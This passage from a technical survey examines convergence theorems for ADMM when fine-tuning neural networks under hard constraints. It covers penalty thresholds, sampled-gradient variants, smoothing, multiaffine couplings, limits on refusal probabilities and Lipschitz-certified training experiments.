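Huang, Singhania and colleagues (2020), in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Quantization*, state the threshold in this form, and Lee and colleagues repeat it for pruning language models. In the worst case, μ equals L and the condition becomes (ρ − 2L)(ρ + L) > 0, or ρ > 2L.

The augmented Lagrangian cannot fall forever. Substituting −∇f(θ) for ρu shows that it is always at least

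f(z) + ((ρ − L)/2) ‖θ − z‖².

If the loss is bounded below on C, the total decrease is finite, so d must tend to zero. The consensus gap is at most Ld/ρ, so it also tends to zero.

The same inequality bounds the loss of the feasible copy. Suppose both copies start at the same feasible point, with ρu equal to minus the gradient there. The augmented Lagrangian then starts at f(z) and never increases, so the feasible copy's loss never exceeds its starting value. This is useful if the original model already satisfies the constraint, but less so for pruning, where the first projection may ruin the model and the guarantee only prevents ADMM from making it worse.

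Themelis and Patrinos (2017), in *Douglas-Rachford splitting and ADMM for nonconvex optimization*, lower the threshold to the larger of L and 2μ. That is still 2L when μ = L, but only L for a convex loss. They also prove that no lower threshold works for all problems of this kind. One of their counterexamples has a convex loss, Lx²/2, and a single weight that must be −1 or 1. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, θ ends up alternating between 0.2 and −0.2 while z alternates between 1 and −1, so the gap between them stays at 0.8. With ρ = 2, θ and z converge to the same value, either 1 or −1. A nonconvex permitted set can therefore cause cycling even when the loss is convex, which may explain the cycles that Boža saw when he capped the number of nonzero weights.

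Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to any closed and bounded permitted set, but Huang and colleagues argue that A3 fails for discrete sets, because the best value it refers to does not exist outside the set. The proof seems to use A3 only at points that ADMM has visited, which are all in the set. In any case, the theorem of Themelis and Patrinos requires only that the set be closed and that the problem have a solution, so a developer who wants to round or prune weights can rely on it.

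The value of L is unknown for a large network. Themelis and Patrinos suggest starting with a guess and checking after each round whether the augmented Lagrangian has fallen by a required amount. If it has not, the developer doubles ρ and repeats the round, which can happen only finitely many times. By contrast, Boyd and colleagues' rule sometimes halves ρ too, which can take it below the threshold. Checking the augmented Lagrangian requires the loss on the full training set, not just a small batch.

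Convergence can still be proved when the θ-update has some error. Wang and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the errors have a finite sum and the other steps of the proof remain valid. Huang and colleagues assume that the weights stay bounded and prove convergence with ρ = 6L when each update is close enough to the exact minimiser that the error is at most a tenth of the gap and at most a tenth of the distance θ just moved. Updates from random batches usually do not satisfy these bounds, and the next section covers theorems for them.

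### The threshold in an example

In the earlier example, the loss is 1 − x² for x between 0 and 1, and the limit is x ≤ 0.5. The permitted set is the interval from 0 to 0.5. The second derivative of the loss is −2, so L = μ = 2 and the threshold is 4. Starting from z = 0.5 and u = 0 with ρ = 6, ADMM gives:

| Round | θ | z | ρu | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
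| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.7656 |
| 4 | 0.4688 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.7539 |

The augmented Lagrangian rises in round 1 because u = 0 is the wrong starting value. The negative gradient at θ = 0.5 is 1, so ρu should start at 1. From round 2 onwards, ρu equals the negative gradient, 2θ, and the augmented Lagrangian falls every round. The derivation above gives a fall of at least (2 − 2/3)d². In round 2, θ moves by 0.375, so this bound is 0.1875, which equals the actual fall from 1.0 to 0.8125.

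As long as z stays at 0.5, the error in θ changes by the same factor each round as in the plain augmented Lagrangian method, which needed ρ above 4. So the general threshold is exact here.

With ρ = 3, the result depends on the update order and on whether θ is kept between 0 and 1, neither of which mattered at ρ = 6. If we keep θ in that interval and update in the order θ, z, u, θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the theorem's order, θ goes to 1, then to 0, and stays there. The gap between the two copies is then zero, but 0 is the worst permitted point. If we let θ leave the interval, it swings to 1.5, −1.5, 3, −4.5 and further out. The theorem covers none of these runs because ρ is too small.

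### A problem that the augmented Lagrangian method cannot solve

Splitting the variables can also help ADMM converge where the plain augmented Lagrangian method does not. Wang and colleagues prove this for the problem

minimise x² − y² subject to x = y and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The objective is zero whenever x = y, so every permitted point is a solution. The plain method minimises over x and y together. The best x is 1 when the multiplier is positive and −1 when it is negative, and each choice pushes the multiplier towards the opposite sign. With ρ = 10, x jumps between 1 and −1 in every round, and the gap between x and y settles at about 0.67. Wang and colleagues show that the method diverges for any bounded sequence of penalties.

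ADMM updates x with y fixed, so x cannot jump to the far end of the interval. From the first full round onwards, the multiplier is −2y, and the x-update returns the point of the interval nearest to y. With ρ = 6 and y = 1.5, the next values are x = 1 and y = 0.75, and one round later both variables are 0.75 and stay there. Wang and colleagues prove that ADMM stops after finitely many rounds for any ρ above 4. This condition agrees with the general threshold, because the last block is −y², for which L = μ = 2.

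They conclude that ADMM may be the better choice for some nonconvex problems with nonsmooth terms. However, the example only weakly supports using ADMM in fine-tuning, because the difficulty comes from splitting the variable into x and y. If we replace y with x, the objective is zero everywhere. On the loss 1 − x², the plain method worked without a split.

### What stationarity is worth

With an exact projection, z meets the limit in every round, whether or not ADMM converges. Stationarity concerns the task loss, so a poor stationary point lowers task performance but does not break the limit. This guarantee no longer holds if the projection is itself a nonconvex fine-tuning problem, as it is for a limit on refusals, because the solver can stop at a stationary point of that problem where the model still breaks the limit.

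Performance can suffer substantially. In the example above, x = 0 is stationary because the loss has zero slope there, even though the loss is higher than at any other permitted point. If ADMM starts at 0 with u = 0, it stays there for every ρ above 4. The theorem does not rule out stopping at 0, even though the point is unstable. With ρ = 6, a trained copy slightly above 0 moves away by half its current value each round.

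For discrete sets the usual definition has no content at all. If each weight must be an integer, there are no small permitted moves, so every permitted point is stationary. Huang and colleagues therefore use a stronger definition. They call a permitted point z ρ-stationary if it is the nearest permitted point, or one of several equally near, to

z − ∇f(z)/ρ.

A point z is ρ-stationary if a gradient step of size 1/ρ from z, followed by projection, can return z. They prove that every limit point of θ is ρ-stationary if ρ is above their threshold. For the loss ½(x − 3)² with x an integer, only 2, 3 and 4 are ρ-stationary when ρ = 2, but every integer from −2 to 8 is ρ-stationary when ρ = 10. A large ρ therefore makes convergence more reliable but allows ADMM to stop at worse points.

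The same thing happens in pruning. At an ordinary stationary point with k nonzero weights, the gradient is zero for the remaining weights but can take any value for the removed ones. A network could therefore keep the wrong weights and still count as stationary. Under the stronger definition, the magnitude of the gradient for each removed weight is at most ρ times the smallest magnitude among the remaining weights. This condition also weakens as ρ grows.

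Since ρu = −∇f(θ), each z-update after the first round is

z = Π_C(θ − ∇f(θ)/ρ),

which is one step of projected gradient descent from the trained copy. When that step lands inside C, the following θ-update moves θ by −∇f(θ)/ρ, with the gradient taken at the new point. With ρ above 2L, a complete minimisation over θ thus achieves about as much as one small gradient step. This gives developers a reason to use a smaller ρ and give up the guarantee.

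Projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then projects the weights themselves, also converges to ρ-stationary points, as Huang and colleagues point out. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer ADMM over this simpler method, but experiments do. Huang and colleagues trained networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, without first training them at full precision. ADMM reached 98.2% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on small colour photographs in ten categories, while projected gradient descent reached 92.7% and 63.5%. Both methods satisfied the constraint, so the difference in accuracy comes from which permitted weights they found. However, the θ-updates were a few passes of ordinary training, and nobody checked that they were accurate enough for the theorems to apply.

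### How far the trained copy can be from the limit

The feasible copy is always in C, so the trained copy is never further from C than the consensus gap. The theorem shows that the gap tends to zero, but it gives no bound for a particular round. Themelis and Patrinos prove that the smallest gap in the first k rounds shrinks faster than 1/√k. At a rate of 1/√k, making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The gap in the last round can be larger than the smallest gap so far.

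For the run with ρ = 6, the argument guarantees that the gap is at most 0.0144 in at least one of the 100 rounds after the first. The actual gap falls below that in round 6, so the bound is very loose. Calculating the bound requires L, μ and the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for a language model. The developer can still measure the gap during training, since both copies are in memory.

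The violation can also be large when the gap is small. Suppose the limit allows a million nonzero weights. The trained copy can be within 0.000001 of the feasible copy, z, and still have all seven billion of its weights nonzero, because tiny weights count as much as large ones. For limits of this kind, only z is usable. For a limit on the total change in the weights, the trained copy exceeds the limit by at most the gap, so using a slightly stricter limit during training can keep it within the original one.

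### Limits that no weights can meet

If no weights meet the limit, C is empty, so the theorems do not apply and a correct projection routine will return an error. The problem is harder to spot when the developer has two limits, such as a cap on the number of nonzero weights and a cap on the total change from the original model. Giving each limit its own feasible copy, z₁ and z₂, and coupling both to θ keeps the projections easy but violates A2, because no θ can equal both copies when they differ.

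When the loss is zero and the limits are contradictory, such as θ ≤ 0 and θ ≥ 1, ADMM can fail to converge. Starting from z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1 and zero multipliers, it sets θ to 0.5 in every round, halfway between the feasible copies z₁ and z₂. Each copy meets its own limit and never moves, while u₁ rises by 0.5 per round and u₂ falls by 0.5, without end. If the gap between θ and the copies does not shrink while the multipliers keep growing in magnitude, the limits may conflict.

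It is not proof, however, because ADMM can fail even when some point meets every limit. Wang and colleagues repeat an example of this from Li and Pong's earlier paper on nonconvex ADMM. One limit requires a point in the plane to lie on the horizontal axis, and the other allows only (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), so (0, 0) meets both. But if θ starts with first coordinate 2 and the multipliers start at zero, that coordinate never changes. The copy of θ that must satisfy the second limit is then always (2, 1) or (2, −1), and ADMM never reaches (0, 0).

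In another paper, *Douglas-Rachford splitting for nonconvex optimization with application to nonconvex feasibility problems* (2014), Li and Pong search for a point common to two sets in a way that does fit the theorems. When one of the sets is convex, they use the squared distance to it as the loss and project onto the other set. A developer could run this search before fine-tuning. If the distance reaches zero, the limits are compatible. If it stops above zero, they may still be compatible, because the search can stop at a poor stationary point. In the example with three points, a search that starts at (2, 1) with ρ = 1.5 stays there, at distance 1 from the axis. The simplest way to ensure that the limits are compatible is to choose ones that the original model already meets.

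## Theorems for sampled gradients, nonsmooth networks and nonlinear couplings

The theorems in the previous section assume that the developer can minimise the loss almost exactly in every round, that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, and that the coupling between the two groups of variables is linear. Fine-tuning a language model breaks the first assumption because each step uses only a small random batch of examples. The other two hold for some networks and limits but not for others. Newer theorems relax these assumptions, usually one at a time.

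### Noise in the multiplier

Stochastic versions of ADMM usually replace the full θ-update with a single gradient step. Let v be the gradient on the current batch and η the step size. The new θ minimises

vᵀ(θ − θ_old) + ‖θ − θ_old‖²/(2η) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u_old‖².

Setting the gradient to zero and using u = u_old + θ − z gives

ρu = −v − (θ − θ_old)/η.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic ADMM with batch size adaptation for nonconvex nonsmooth optimization*, use a more general form of this identity to bound how much the multiplier changes in a round. With exact updates, ρu was minus the full gradient of the loss, but with sampled gradients it contains all the noise of the latest batch. The multiplier is the sum of the gaps, and the noise in each gap is the difference between the noise of two successive batches, divided by ρ. These differences cancel in the sum, leaving only the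 last batch's noise, so the noise neither builds up nor averages out over the rounds.

Suppose each batch randomly shifts the slope of the earlier loss, ½(θ − 3)², up or down by 0.5, while the limit remains θ ≤ 1. With ρ = 1 and θ-updates that minimise the shifted loss exactly, the feasible copy settles at 1. The trained copy fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.29 and breaks the limit in about half the rounds. Raising ρ to 9 reduces that deviation to 0.07 but increases the standard deviation of the force ρu from 0.29 to 0.45. Batches a hundred times larger would make all these fluctuations ten times smaller.

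The average gap does not reveal this behaviour. Over K rounds, it is exactly the total change in u divided by K, so it tends to zero whenever u stays bounded. In the example with ρ = 1, u stays between 1.5 and 2.5 once ADMM has settled. The average gap over 100 rounds is then at most 0.01, although a typical single gap is about 0.29. *Faster Stochastic ADMM for Nonsmooth Composite Convex Optimization in Hilbert Space* (2026) notes that users of ADMM keep the last iterate, while most convergence analyses concern averages over the rounds. Keeping the average of the weights instead would not guarantee at most k nonzero weights, because the average of two vectors that each meet this limit can have 2k.

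A bound on the expected violation has a similar weakness. An expected violation of 0.01 is compatible with 99 training runs that meet the limit and one that exceeds it by 1. *Variance-reduced first-order methods for deterministically constrained stochastic nonconvex optimization* (Lu, Mei and Xiao, 2024) therefore proves a bound that holds in every run. It uses a quadratic penalty method rather than ADMM. The method caps the length of the noisy loss gradient and computes the constraint's gradient exactly, so a growing penalty eventually outweighs any noise. In the simplest case, the bound on the squared violation after k steps is of order k^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

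For a limit on refusals, this method would need to process every listed prompt at each step. It also requires the violation to have a nonzero gradient wherever the constraint is violated. This condition fails even for a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the constraint is ab = 1, the violation at a = b = 0 is 1, but its gradient there is zero.

An exact projection keeps z within the limit despite noise, so the limit could be broken only if the developer releases θ, or if z is a table of outputs rather than a set of weights.

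### Growing batches and momentum

Jin and colleagues study a smooth loss linearly coupled to a second, nonsmooth function, and neither has to be convex. Their result assumes the second function takes only finite values, so it does not strictly cover the indicator function of a permitted set, although the argument seems to require only an exact z-update.

In their analysis, noise can raise a modified augmented Lagrangian by an amount proportional to 1/M in each round, where M is the batch size. The movement of θ lowers it by an amount proportional to the squared length of the step, so small batches are enough while θ is moving fast. Up to a cap, their rule sets M in proportion to 1/‖θ − θ_old‖², measured in the previous round, so the batch becomes a hundred times larger if the steps become ten times shorter.

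The theorem assumes a loss with a bounded gradient and a finite smoothness constant, and unbiased sampled gradients with bounded variance. Its measure of convergence is an expected squared distance from stationarity, which includes the gap between the copies. In the best of the first K rounds, this measure is at most a constant divided by K, plus a floor that depends on the cap on M. Reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds and at most 1/ε² sampled gradients. Jin and colleagues tested the method on linear models with at most 300 features, not on neural networks.

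Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Momentum ADMM for Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization*, keep the batches small and reduce the noise by reusing earlier gradients. Their estimate of the gradient is

v_new = ∇f(θ_new; ξ) + (1 − a)(v − ∇f(θ; ξ)),

where ξ is a fresh sample and a is a number between 0 and 1. Both gradients come from the same sample, so if θ has hardly moved, their noise nearly cancels. With a = 0.01 and almost stationary weights, their bound on the variance of v is about 1% of the bound for a single sample. The price is two gradient computations per sample and more memory. For a model with seven billion weights at 4 bytes each, v takes another 28 GB, and so do the previous weights.

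Here the second function must be convex but may take infinite values, so the theorem covers projection onto a convex set. It applies to a limit on the total change in the weights but not to a limit on the number of nonzero weights. The assumptions on the loss are much the same as those of Jin and colleagues. In one version, a single sample per round suffices if ρ grows like k^(1/3) in round k. The best expected squared distance from stationarity in the first K rounds is then of order K^(−2/3), up to a logarithm, so reaching a level ε takes about 1/ε^1.5 samples instead of 1/ε². The proof gives a faster rate for the gap alone, whose expected square, averaged over the rounds, is of order 1/K up to a logarithm. Making a typical gap ten times smaller would thus take about a hundred times as many rounds.

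Deng and colleagues tested the method on linear classifiers and on image reconstruction. In one test with medical scans and batches of five, it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.17 decibels, compared with 32.27 to 33.05 for the four other methods. A neural network removed noise from the images in this test, but ADMM optimised the image, not the network's weights.

Both theorems assume bounded gradients, which deep networks do not have in general. In the earlier example ½(ab − 1)², both the slope and the curvature grow without limit. Developers often shorten gradients above a certain length, but this breaks another assumption, that the sampled gradients are right on average. *Heterogeneous Stochastic Momentum ADMM for Distributed Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the momentum approach to several workers and also measures convergence by an expected distance from stationarity.

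### PISA makes copies agree

*Preconditioned Inexact Stochastic ADMM for Deep Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments with stochastic ADMM. Its algorithm, PISA, divides the training data into m parts and trains a separate copy of the model, θᵢ, on each. A shared copy z averages them, adjusted by their multipliers, and the constraint is θᵢ = z for every i. Only optional weight decay restricts z, so the constraint makes the copies agree but does not limit what the final model may do.

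PISA needs only one assumption about the loss, that its gradient is Lipschitz on a bounded region. Zhou and colleagues prove that the weights stay in such a region, so they need not assume bounded gradients or bounded variance. They also prove that the distance between the weights and their limit shrinks by at least a constant factor γ per round, where γ is between 3/4 and 1. This is surprisingly fast for a method with noisy gradients, and it is possible because PISA divides ρ by γ in every round, which makes the coupling grow and the steps shrink exponentially.

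Weights can also converge because their steps become too short to reach a solution. For example, with one data part, exact gradients, the loss ½(θ − 3)², a start at 0 and an initial ρ of 8, the shared copy stops at about 1.12 when γ = 3/4, although the minimum is at 3. When γ = 0.99, it ends within 0.0001 of 3. To show that the limit is stationary, Zhou and colleagues therefore require γ to approach 1 as the planned number of rounds grows. A convergence rate of γ^T then need not improve with more planned rounds. If γ = 1 − 1/T for T rounds, for example, γ^T stays near 0.37 as T grows.

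Updates of this kind can train large networks. A variant of PISA trained GPT-2 language models with 125 million, 330 million and 1.5 billion weights on web text, and its lead in validation loss over the other optimisers grew with model size. In a test with handwritten digits, each of ten workers held images of only one digit. A PISA variant reached 94.97% accuracy, while the best of four standard methods for such distributed data reached 54.33%. On ordinary image classification, PISA did slightly better than the alternatives on two networks for small photographs and slightly worse than gradient descent with momentum on a third.

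One could add a safety limit by projecting z onto a permitted set C after each averaging step, but the theorem does not cover this change. Increasing ρ exponentially would also work poorly with discrete limits, because ADMM could soon become stuck with its first choice of which weights to keep.

### Kinks in the network

The slope of a ReLU unit, max(0, x), jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so a loss that contains such units generally has no finite smoothness constant L. When θ crosses a kink, the multiplier can jump no matter how short the step is, so the convergence proof no longer holds.

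ADMM can still converge on such a loss. *Distributed Derivative-Free Optimization Using Inexact ADMM and Trust-Region Methods* (2025) reports that the gaps between the workers' copies went to zero on a ReLU network with only ten weights.

The standard repair is smoothing. One can replace max(0, x) with the softplus function

t · ln(1 + e^(x/t)),

where a smaller t gives a closer fit. The largest error is t · ln 2, at x = 0, and the largest curvature is 1/(4t):

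| t | Largest error | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0069 | 25 |

Making the approximation ten times closer multiplies the curvature at the kink by ten and can raise the required ρ by a similar factor. Deng and colleagues used softplus with t = 1 to make their denoising network differentiable.

The theorem then holds for the smoothed network. If the developer switches back to ReLU before release, the weights still satisfy any limits on them, but the outputs change, and later layers can amplify the change. The developer would therefore need to recheck any limits on outputs. Releasing the smoothed network avoids this.

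This repair is unnecessary for many language models. GPT-2 and Llama 2 use smooth activation functions, so their losses have finite curvature on any bounded set of weights.

### Limits that count unsafe answers

Smoothing the network does not help if the constraint itself is a step function. Suppose a model either refuses a harmful prompt or complies with it, whichever is more probable. For prompt i, let sᵢ(θ) be the log-probability of complying minus the log-probability of refusing, so the answer is unsafe when sᵢ(θ) > 0. A developer might require that at most 5 of 100 listed prompts get unsafe answers. As θ varies, the number of unsafe answers stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

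Projection is no easier. Finding the nearest permitted weights would require choosing which five of the 100 prompts may remain unsafe, and there are about 75 million possible choices. Each choice would require solving the repair problem described earlier for the other 95 prompts.

A surrogate loss replaces the count with a function that has a useful slope. One choice, the hinge max(0, 1 + sᵢ), is above 1 for every unsafe answer. If its average over the prompts is at most 0.05, at most 5% of the answers are unsafe. However, this limit also excludes some acceptable models. A single prompt with sᵢ = 9 contributes 10, which raises the average over 100 prompts to at least 0.1, so a model with one unsafe answer can break a limit meant to allow five. The hinge also has a kink, which one can smooth in the same way as a ReLU's.

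The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)), is smooth and never exceeds 1, so no single prompt can dominate the average. But an unsafe answer may contribute only slightly more than 0.5, so an average of 0.05 guarantees only that fewer than 10% of the answers are unsafe. The sigmoid is also almost flat for the worst prompts, with a slope of about 0.0001 at sᵢ = 9, so training does little to correct them.

If the model samples its answers at random, the probability of an unsafe answer is already a smooth function of the weights. But a language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so unless a filter removes some texts, no weights satisfy the limit "no unsafe output" exactly, and the developer has to accept some tolerance, such as a refusal probability of at least 0.9. Very strict tolerances are hard to meet by training on samples. If one answer in 10,000 is unsafe, only about 1% of batches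 of 100 answers contain one, and the other batches contain no evidence of the problem.

### Products of blocks

*ADMM for Multiaffine Constrained Optimization* (Gao, Goldfarb and Curtis, 2018) allows couplings in which groups of variables multiply each other. A coupling is multiaffine if it becomes a linear equation, possibly with a constant term, when all groups but one are fixed. For example, ab = 1 is multiaffine, but a = b² is not. Each update therefore still minimises a quadratic penalty on a linear expression, a problem that often has an explicit solution.

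Their theorem requires that some variables in the last group enter the coupling linearly and can balance any value of the products, and that the objective is smooth in these variables. If ρ is large enough and the objective grows without bound as the permitted variables do, ADMM has limit points, all of which satisfy the coupling. Further conditions on the other groups make these points stationary. *Last-iterate Convergence of ADMM on Multi-affine Quadratic Equality Constrained Problem* (2026) calls the assumptions strict because the objective must not depend on certain variables. It studies whether ADMM can converge at a linear rate when the products have only a small effect on the coupling, and reports experiments in which ADMM converges at that rate.

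Gao and colleagues show what can happen without the extra variables. They minimise a² + b² subject to ab = 1, which has solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If ADMM starts at b = 0, the product ab does not depend on a, so the a-update returns 0, and the b-update then returns 0 for the same reason. The gap ab − 1 stays at −1, and the multiplier falls by ρ every round without limit. Both variables stay at 0, which violates the constraint, however large ρ is.

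One can meet the theorem's conditions by writing ab − 1 = s, where s is a slack variable, and adding (w/2)s² to the loss. But this turns the hard constraint back into a fixed penalty, so s need not be zero. The best product ab is 0.8 when w = 10 and 0.98 when w = 100. An indicator that forces s to be zero would keep the constraint hard, but the theorem excludes it because it is not smooth. Gao and colleagues suspect that this limitation comes from ADMM itself and not just from their proof.

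They also apply the theory to neural networks with separate variables for every layer, as in the method of Taylor and colleagues. The theory covers the product of a layer's weights and inputs but not the activation function, so they smooth the activation function and add a quadratic penalty for any mismatch between a layer's stored output and the value its activation function would give. The stored outputs can therefore meet a limit that the real network breaks. Adding multipliers for these mismatches might remove the error, but Taylor and colleagues found that a separate multiplier for every layer constraint made training extremely unstable, as Alavi Foumani (2020) recounts in *An Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Feed-forward Neural Networks*.

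Products also appear when a certificate is coupled to a network's weights. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) therefore certifies a controller only after separately checking the final, fixed network, even if ADMM has converged.

### Coupling through a whole transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains many operations that are not multiaffine. Its attention layers multiply queries by keys, which is multiaffine, but then turn the results into weights with exponentials and a division. Its normalisation layers divide by the size of their input, and its activation functions are curved. Giving each intermediate result its own variables would isolate these operations but would not make them linear.

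It would also take a lot of memory. Llama 2 with seven billion weights has 32 layers of width 4,096, so storing one vector per layer for each token of 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each takes about 262 GB at 4 bytes per number, not counting multipliers or the values inside each layer. *Convergent Proximal Multiblock ADMM for Nonconvex Dynamics-Constrained Optimization* (2025) covers couplings in which each state is a nonlinear function of the previous one, as in the successive layers of a network, but its method would require storing the same vectors.

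The alternative is the coupling z = F(θ) from the earlier refusal example, which involves only the network's final outputs. *Convergence rates for an inexact linearized ADMM for nonsmooth nonconvex optimization* (El Bourkhissi and Necoara, 2025) proves convergence for couplings of the form F(θ) + Gz = 0, where G is a matrix with full row rank. Setting G = −I gives z = F(θ). In each round, the algorithm linearizes F at the current θ and approximately solves the resulting subproblem. Within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², it finds a point where the gap and the stationarity errors are at most ε.

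This theorem is the closest match to a limit on refusals, but three of its conditions are a problem here. It uses full gradients, including the derivative of F for every listed prompt. It assumes that the multipliers stay bounded, which may fail if no weights can meet the limit. It also requires the forces that can hold z at a point of the permitted set to change gradually from one point to the next. If the refusal probability must be at least 0.9, z must be at least −0.105. At exactly −0.105 the force can have any strength, but just above that value it is zero. This jump violates the third condition, so the theorem allows smooth equality limits but not this one-sided limit.

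One can rewrite the limit as F(θ) − s = −0.105, with a nonnegative slack variable s updated together with θ. But z then has only one permitted value, and ADMM reduces to an augmented Lagrangian method with linearised steps. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for nonlinear constrained convex problems* (2026) likewise notes that, even with slack variables, the existing theorems for nonlinear equalities do not cover its inequality constraints. *A Bregman proximal linearized ADMM for fractional programming with nonlinear coupling constraints* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends linearisation to losses that are ratios, but does not resolve these difficulties. Giacomelli and colleagues, who copy the outputs of simulated controllers, conclude that neither the classical theorems nor the newer nonconvex ones directly cover their training, in which each θ-update is a limited number of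 gradient steps.

### Which assumptions survive

| Assumption | Status in language model fine-tuning | Best available repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact θ-updates | Fails: each step uses a small batch | Growing batches (Jin and colleagues) or momentum (Deng and colleagues), with bounds on expected values in the best round |
| Bounded gradients and noise | Not guaranteed, because layers multiply each other | Zhou and colleagues do without it, but only to make copies agree |
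| Bounds that hold for the released model | Missing from the stochastic ADMM theorems above | Release z if it is a set of weights with an exact projection; otherwise test θ |
| Smooth loss | Holds on bounded sets of weights with smooth activations; fails with ReLU | Softplus, with a larger ρ and a result for the smoothed network |
| A limit with a useful gradient or projection | Fails for counts of unsafe answers | A hinge, which is too strict, or a threshold on refusal probabilities |
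| Linear coupling | Holds for θ = z; fails for copied outputs | El Bourkhissi and Necoara for smooth equality limits with full gradients; otherwise an augmented Lagrangian without copies |

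## Experiments on small networks with provable limits

Several groups have used ADMM to train small networks under limits that a certificate can show to hold for every input in a stated range. Some networks classify images, and their output must not change too quickly as the input changes. Others control a machine and must bring it back to rest while keeping it within a safe range. These experiments are the closest published work to enforcing a safety property on a network with ADMM.

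### Capping how fast the output can change

A tiny change to an image's pixels can make a classifier change its answer. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) guard against this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If a classifier keeps this ratio at or below κ, then for any input, tested or not, no change shorter than m/(√2 · κ) can alter the answer, where m is the top score's lead over the next one on that input.

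Computing the exact ratio is intractable in general, so Pauli and colleagues use a certificate that may overestimate the ratio but never underestimates it. Take a network with one hidden unit, b · tanh(ax), and compare two inputs that differ by d. The hidden unit's input changes by ad. Let h be the change in its output. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so h lies between 0 and ad, and therefore

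h(ad − h) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by bh, so the limit requires b²h² ≤ κ²d². To prove this, it is enough to find a number t ≥ 0 such that

κ²d² − b²h² ≥ 2t · h(ad − h) for all d and h,

because the right-hand side is never negative for changes that tanh can produce.

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and h that must never be negative. This is the same as requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite. With an extra row and column that turn b² into b, the matrix has the rows

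(κ², −ta, 0), (−ta, 2t, −b) and (0, −b, 1).

If t is fixed, every entry depends linearly on the weights a and b, so the requirement is a linear matrix inequality, which convex solvers can handle. For κ = 1 and t = 1, it reduces to a² + b² ≤ 2. In a larger network, t becomes a diagonal matrix T with one number for each hidden unit.

Pauli and colleagues then apply the usual ADMM updates with the coupling θ = z. The projection finds the weights nearest to θ + u that satisfy the inequality. In the example, it moves a point onto a disc of radius √2. For a real network, the projection is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem with a linear matrix inequality among its constraints.

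According to the paper's Theorem 6, the ratio of the network with weights z is at most κ throughout training. The proof is short because the solver imposes the inequality every time it computes z. The theorem does not cover θ, the copy that learns from the data. For example, if z = (1, 1) and θ = (1.2, 1.2), the ratio is 1 for z but 1.44 for θ. A developer can still release z, because it contains all the network's weight matrices. The biases can come from the trained copy, since they do not affect the ratio.

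The inequality excludes many networks that meet the limit. The ratio of b · tanh(ax) is exactly |ab|, so the weights (2, 0.4) give 0.8 and should be acceptable for κ = 1. But they lie outside the disc, and the projection shrinks them to about (1.39, 0.28), where the ratio is only 0.38. With t = 0.16 instead of 1, the original weights would have satisfied the inequality. But the matrix contains the product ta, so optimizing t and a together would make the problem nonconvex.

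Pauli and colleagues therefore fix T in advance. They advise first training the network normally, then using the result to choose T and initialize ADMM, which makes their method a kind of fine-tuning. ADMM can also update T as a separate group of variables, but this requires more computation.

A certificate can also be trusted only if the theorem behind it is correct. An earlier method by other researchers allowed T to have off-diagonal entries, which gave tighter bounds. Pauli and colleagues found a network with two hidden units for which those bounds were wrong. Its output follows a cosine curve, so the true ratio is about 1, but the earlier inequality could be satisfied with any bound above zero.

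### From ADMM to a barrier

The 2020 experiments used two small classifiers. One had two hidden layers of 10 units and sorted points in the plane into three classes. The other had one hidden layer of 50 units and about 10,000 weights, and recognised handwritten digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Bound on the ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
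| Points | Penalty on squared weights | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| Points | ADMM | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| Digits | Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
| Digits | Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| Digits | ADMM | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On the digits, ADMM reduced the bound by a factor of eleven and accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. For an image whose top score leads by 5, this raises the size of input change that provably cannot change the predicted class from 0.04 to 0.40. But these runs did not test Theorem 6, because they used another version of the method, which adds κ² to the loss with a fixed penalty weight.

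Results for a hard cap came two years later, when Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, trained a network of the same size on points in the plane with the ratio capped at 50. They ran each method from 20 random starts:

| Training | Highest bound in 20 runs | Mean accuracy | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28,197 | 86.8% | 1 |
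| ADMM | 49.10 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 49.54 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| Barrier, fixed T | 48.07 | 90.4% | 1.30 |
| Barrier, trained T | 44.68 | 90.3% | 1.15 |

All the constrained methods met the cap in every run, but ADMM was by far the slowest and the least accurate. On handwritten digits, ADMM took 104 times as long as ordinary training, and the barrier method took 1.74 times as long. The barrier network was also more accurate, at 98.2% against 88.3% for the ADMM network. The accuracy comparison is not quite fair, because the ADMM network had a bound of 7.8 and the barrier network had a bound of 16.7.

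The long training times were the group's main reason for moving to a barrier. This method keeps a single copy of the weights and minimises

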